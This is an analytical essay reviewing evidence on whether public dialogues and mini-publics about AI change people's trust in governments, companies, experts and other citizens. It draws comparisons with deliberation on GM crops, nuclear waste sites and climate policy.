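In May and June 2025, 144 people in Britain each spent three and a half hours learning about and discussing an AI tool that the government was developing. The share who agreed that they trusted public sector organisations to use AI responsibly rose from 34 per cent beforehand to 45 per cent afterwards, according to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025). Before-and-after figures for trust in an institution have been published for few AI dialogues, and this one did not cover catastrophic risk.

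The figure also covers only one kind of trust. A participant can leave a meeting with more trust in the technology, the experts who explained it, the company that paid for the event, the government, or the other people at her table, without changing her mind about the rest.

### Public bodies and sponsors

The tool, Consult, sorts the public's responses to government consultations into themes, which officials then check. Eighteen small groups watched videos about it and discussed them with a facilitator. The share of participants who trusted public bodies rose from 34 to 45 per cent, a difference of about 16 people. The margin of error on that change depends on how many people changed their minds in each direction. It would be about 6 points if 20 people gained trust and four lost it, but about 11 points, as large as the change itself, if 40 gained trust and 24 lost it.

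Nesta describes no control group, so part of the rise in trust may have come from participants wanting to please their hosts. The developer and an independent AI expert had also reviewed the video scripts. But the main difficulty is that participants examined one modest tool, from a team willing to let the public assess it, and then said how far they trusted public bodies in general. They could not judge from what they learned about Consult whether a police force would use facial recognition responsibly. Even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent manipulation of the tool, more than 75 per cent were still concerned about it, so their trust did not depend on feeling reassured about everything.

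There is less evidence about trust in companies. In *Rebuilding Trust?*, Kim, Dale and Tsoir use the control group from Meta's chatbot forum to estimate whether deliberation changed people's trust in one another and in Meta, the forum's sponsor. In their conference abstract, they describe earlier findings on deliberation and trust as mixed, but don't report whether trust rose or fell in Meta's forum.

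BIT, a behavioural science consultancy that worked on the forum, reports that participants valued the event, crediting the experts and the quality of the discussions. Towards the end, they urged technology companies to keep holding such events and to be more transparent. This shows that they liked the forum, but not that they trusted Meta more than before, since distrust of a company often leads people to ask for transparency.

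### Why might talking raise trust?

One explanation for why dialogue might raise trust is that people see the process as fair. People may accept a decision they dislike if they think those in charge reached it fairly, which political scientists call losers' consent. If this is right, trust should rise even among people on the losing side, and among people who didn't attend but are told the event was fair.

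Another possible explanation is that people trust those who listen to them. If so, participants who speak should gain more trust than those who only watch. The gain should also disappear if the listener could act on what participants said but plainly ignores it.

Psychologists who study risk have also found that people trust those who seem to share their values, often without checking their competence. Dialogue should therefore divide an audience. Suppose a scientist says she would accept a ten-year delay to new medicines to avoid a small chance of disaster. A listener who agrees may trust her more, while one with a sick child may trust her less. Average trust could stay the same even though both listeners changed their minds.

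The last explanation is that people judge an expert's competence by watching her answer questions. They should trust her more if she handles a hard question well and less if she dodges it, but there is little reason for either effect to extend to her employer. If this explanation is right, live questions should also build more trust than a recorded talk, but Nesta's trial of live expert sessions found no sign of an added effect on attitudes.

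### Trusting a decision that goes against you

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two explanations almost directly. In the experiment, 181 American workers voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic job applicants. The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, and no experts were involved.

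Random assignment determined both who first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions and who saw a display of other participants, with their predicted views and recordings of them describing their experiences. All participants then learned that each decision had gone against them.

Among people who had not been through the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations but hardly changed views on the policies. Willingness to abide by the result rose by 0.34, an estimate that is only borderline significant. These results fit the fair-procedure explanation, but part of the 0.71 may reflect how bad the comparison group's experience was. People in that group voted, saw a result and learned nothing about anyone else, which one of them called "so impersonal".

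The interview results count against the second explanation. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly raise their trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, to about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. With roughly 45 people in each group, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.36, so the display may not have affected their trust at all. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and reacted more strongly when they lost. If so, ignoring people's views does more harm to trust after they have been asked for those views at length.

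### Strangers, experts and the technology

People who saw the display also rated other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect, but were not reliably more curious about them or more willing to meet them. One viewer said that knowing a person's background helped her understand his opinion, "but I still disagree". Citizens seem to need less agreement to trust each other than one might expect, at least when they don't have to work with the other side afterwards.

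A search found no dialogue on AI that included a before-and-after measure of trust in the experts who spoke. Such a measure would be hard to interpret for catastrophic risk because experts disagree about it. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, listeners can find both sincere and competent but cannot accept both estimates, and a question about trust in "the experts" would not show which one they believed.

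Dealing directly with elected officials may also increase citizens' trust in political institutions, according to Värttö, Jäske and colleagues in *Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues*. However, they noted that no controlled experiments had tested what happens when politicians join a mini-public.

Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that Deliberative Polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Optimism isn't quite the same as trust, since people can expect great benefits from a system they would never leave unsupervised. People can also trust AI products more than they trust institutions. In an online dialogue among 1,052 people across 68 countries, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than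 elected leaders*. These figures describe the people who joined that dialogue and don't show that taking part changed their views. But they do show that a single score for "trust in AI governance" would be misleading.

### An AI in charge of the discussion

Organisers who use AI to summarise arguments and moderate so that they can reach thousands of people could lose people's trust before the discussion starts. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising contributions, checking facts and calming disruptive speakers. Each person saw six tasks, with three randomly assigned to an AI and the other three to a human.

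People were less interested in joining a discussion when an AI moderated it, and they expected the discussion to be worse. Their interest was 0.30 points lower on a scale where the average answer was 3.95, a difference of only about 0.15 standard deviations. Respondents were reacting to a description, so they might have viewed an AI moderator more favorably after trying one.

Interest in AI-run discussions fell more among people who saw AI as riskier, which matters more here than the average drop. Each additional point on a scale of perceived AI risk increased the drop by 0.13. Someone two points above the average on that scale would be about 0.56 points less interested in such a discussion, and someone two points below it only 0.04 points less. If organisers used AI to run a dialogue about AI catastrophe, the most worried people would be the most likely to stay away. The remaining participants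 would make the public look less worried than it is, even if the moderator were perfectly neutral.

### Crops, nuclear waste and climate

Governments have more experience of dialogue on older technologies than on AI. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops, with hundreds of local meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. The independent board in charge reported widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. It also found that the more people engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes became.

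Open meetings attract people who already feel strongly, and a separate survey that summer found the wider public more ambivalent. To allow for this, the organisers also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement, who met twice and looked into the subject between meetings. They too became more worried about most of the risks, though they saw more merit in some uses, such as medical ones. Nobody measured trust before the debate in a way that would show whether it fell, so the debate may only have let people voice mistrust they already had.

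In the GM debate, as with AI, companies were pushing a product, scientists could not rule out long-term surprises, and many people suspected that the government had already decided. Britain could refuse to grow GM crops, and shoppers could refuse to buy them, but no country can protect itself from a global AI catastrophe by keeping AI products off its own market.

Searches for nuclear waste sites show what happens when the public can refuse. In Sweden, residents of the northern municipalities of Storuman and Malå voted in the 1990s against further work on a repository, and the waste company left. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear power station, stayed in talks for more than two decades. It had public money to commission its own reviews, and its council approved the repository in 2020. In north-west England, Cumbria County Council ended a similar search in 2013. One of its concerns was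 that its right to withdraw was not yet written into law.

Patient dialogue may have built trust in Östhammar, but a town with a veto also needs less trust, because it can stop the project if the company misleads it. The residents were also unusual in that many knew people who worked at the power station. Nuclear waste is like catastrophic AI risk in that it inspires dread and nobody can run a full test in advance, but a repository has one location and one group of neighbours who can refuse it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a body that could halt a training run and pay for its own experts.

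Climate change is the closest match to AI catastrophe in scale, because it threatens everyone and one country's restraint is not enough. LSE's *The impact of deliberative mini-publics* reviews 121 articles on mini-publics about climate and energy and finds gaps in research on how they affect justice and accountability. However, an assembly on AI catastrophe would lack the broad scientific agreement on causes that lets members of a climate assembly concentrate on what to do.

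### People who did not attend

A mini-public may have 100 members in a country of 60 million people. Even if every member came to trust a regulator, national opinion would not measurably change unless the members' work led other people to trust it too. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that media coverage could have this effect by letting viewers hear the arguments that persuaded people like themselves.

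The evidence so far is modest. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of democratic innovations on citizens*, Theuwis, Jacobs and van Ham pooled 100 quantitative studies and found that taking part in mini-publics improves people's political attitudes and knowledge. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, Van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 for lasting effects on participants and any effects on people who did not take part. They judged the evidence for most of these effects to be tentative.

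Telling outsiders how well an event was designed mostly doesn't win them over, though it should if the fair-procedure explanation is correct. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* examines the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel studies a ballot proposal and writes a guide for other American voters. Respondents were unsure about these panels or leaned towards distrust, and learning details of the design did not help. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less after learning that it had heard balanced testimony from both sides, perhaps because they noticed only that partisans had been involved.

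The panels' guides still informed voters and changed their minds, largely regardless of whether the voters trusted the panels. In an experiment on a mini-public about climate policy, reading the recommendations and the reasons for them raised trust, while most details about the organisation behind the mini-public did not. An assembly on AI risk might therefore do better to publish its arguments than to advertise its fairness.

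How organisers choose a mini-public's members may matter less than they hope. Jacobs and Kaufmann, in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people see a decision as more legitimate when a mini-public is involved than when citizens have no say, but that a process open to anyone who wants to join is seen as just as legitimate. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, write that the public generally trusts mini-publics, though often for different reasons. This is more favourable than the American result, but the difference may simply reflect the different countries and panels.

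### When nobody acts on the advice

*Scaling Up?* reports an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, in which mini-publics made decisions seem more legitimate to the wider public, but largely when the government followed their recommendations. Whether elected politicians or voters in a referendum overruled the recommendations made no difference. The gain in perceived legitimacy came from people with low political trust.

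This is evidence that outsiders gained no trust, not that they lost any. Participants may react more sharply. President Emmanuel Macron had promised the 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". At their last meeting, in February 2021, they rated how the government had taken account of those proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10. The interviewees in the American experiment also gained less trust after losing, which suggests that effort makes disappointment worse. In Britain, the report on the national debate found little support for early cultivation of GM crops, but six months later ministers approved one variety of GM maize in principle.

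AI companies keep the final decision too. Meta says it receives the survey results and main discussion themes from its forums, then works to apply the findings. It has also promised to tell participants what it did with their input, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. This promise is easier to keep than a promise to follow their recommendations, and it lets participants see when a company has ignored them.

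Consult's developers went further and published a reply. People had objected to the tool's reliance on OpenAI's models, and the developers answered that they were testing alternatives. They also accepted the other recommendations. But testing another supplier's model takes little effort. If an assembly on catastrophic risk recommended that companies stop training more powerful systems, no single company or government could carry this out worldwide, and each would have strong commercial or military reasons to refuse. An organiser who implied otherwise would be setting participants up for disappointment.

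### Should trust be the goal?

BIT says one benefit of deliberation is that it can "increase the public's confidence in actions taken on controversial topics". Critics find this troubling because public confidence helps whoever takes those actions, whether or not they deserve it. A company could hold a pleasant weekend of deliberation for 1,000 people and gain acceptance for a dangerous product without making it safer.

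The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that the worry is realistic, though they designed it for a different purpose. To make sure that everyone lost, they decided the outcomes beforehand and chose which profiles each person saw so that the crowd appeared to support the result. Seeing this display raised trust in the decision, even though no vote had produced it. One participant who saw no display complained that the process looked "rigged". Another, who did see it, suspected that the percentages were not real, but hearing his own recording persuaded him that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but his suspicion about the percentages was fair. Researchers can use this technique legitimately, but it would also be very effective in public relations.

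Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, describe the political theorist Cristina Lafont's concern that mini-publics may bypass debate among the wider public and create a new elite. Other critics add that the members are not formally accountable to anyone. On this view, a citizen who accepts a safety standard because an assembly approved it has only moved her trust from one group she cannot check to another.

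Dialogue can give people better grounds for distrust as well as trust. The 77 newcomers to the GM debate grew more worried as they learned more, and participants in Meta's forum turned against letting chatbots use people's conversations without telling them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more.

Average trust is therefore a poor measure of a dialogue's success. Suppose half the public trusts each of two AI companies, but only the first tests its systems properly. A dialogue that raises trust in both to 60 per cent increases the average but misleads people about the second company. A dialogue that raises trust in the first to 65 per cent and lowers trust in the second to 35 per cent is more useful, but the average stays at 50 per cent, so an organiser who looked only at that figure would report no effect.

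The reply works only if participants get the information that could justify distrust. A company that chooses the topic, supplies the facts and leaves out its own safety failures cannot claim that the public has tested its trustworthiness. Experts also disagree about what a trustworthy AI company would have to do about catastrophic risk. In many cases, a dialogue could therefore show whether a company keeps its promises, which outsiders can check, but not whether those promises are enough.

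### Would more trust weaken support for regulation?

How dialogue affects support for a slowdown depends on whom people come to trust. If the associations Bullock and colleagues found were causal, raising trust in government, companies and AI equally would reduce support. But a dialogue that raised trust in government by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in companies by 0.2 would increase support by about 0.12.

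Nesta's statement about trusting public bodies to use AI responsibly mixes two of these. Someone who agrees with it may have gained confidence in officials, in the technology or in both, and the implications for regulation differ. The statement is also about government using AI, whereas catastrophic risk mainly calls for government to regulate companies.

Trust in a regulator could also change which rules people want. People who think an agency is competent may prefer that it license powerful systems, while those who think companies will easily outwit it may see a ban as the only rule simple enough to enforce. Rising trust might then shift support from a ban to licensing. A survey with a single question about "regulation" would not detect this shift.

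Participants in Nesta's workshops still cared about rules after their trust increased. Eighty-five per cent chose human oversight as one of the most important safeguards, and participants were often surprised that some safeguards were not compulsory. One said of the proposed guidelines, "I want them to be mandatory."
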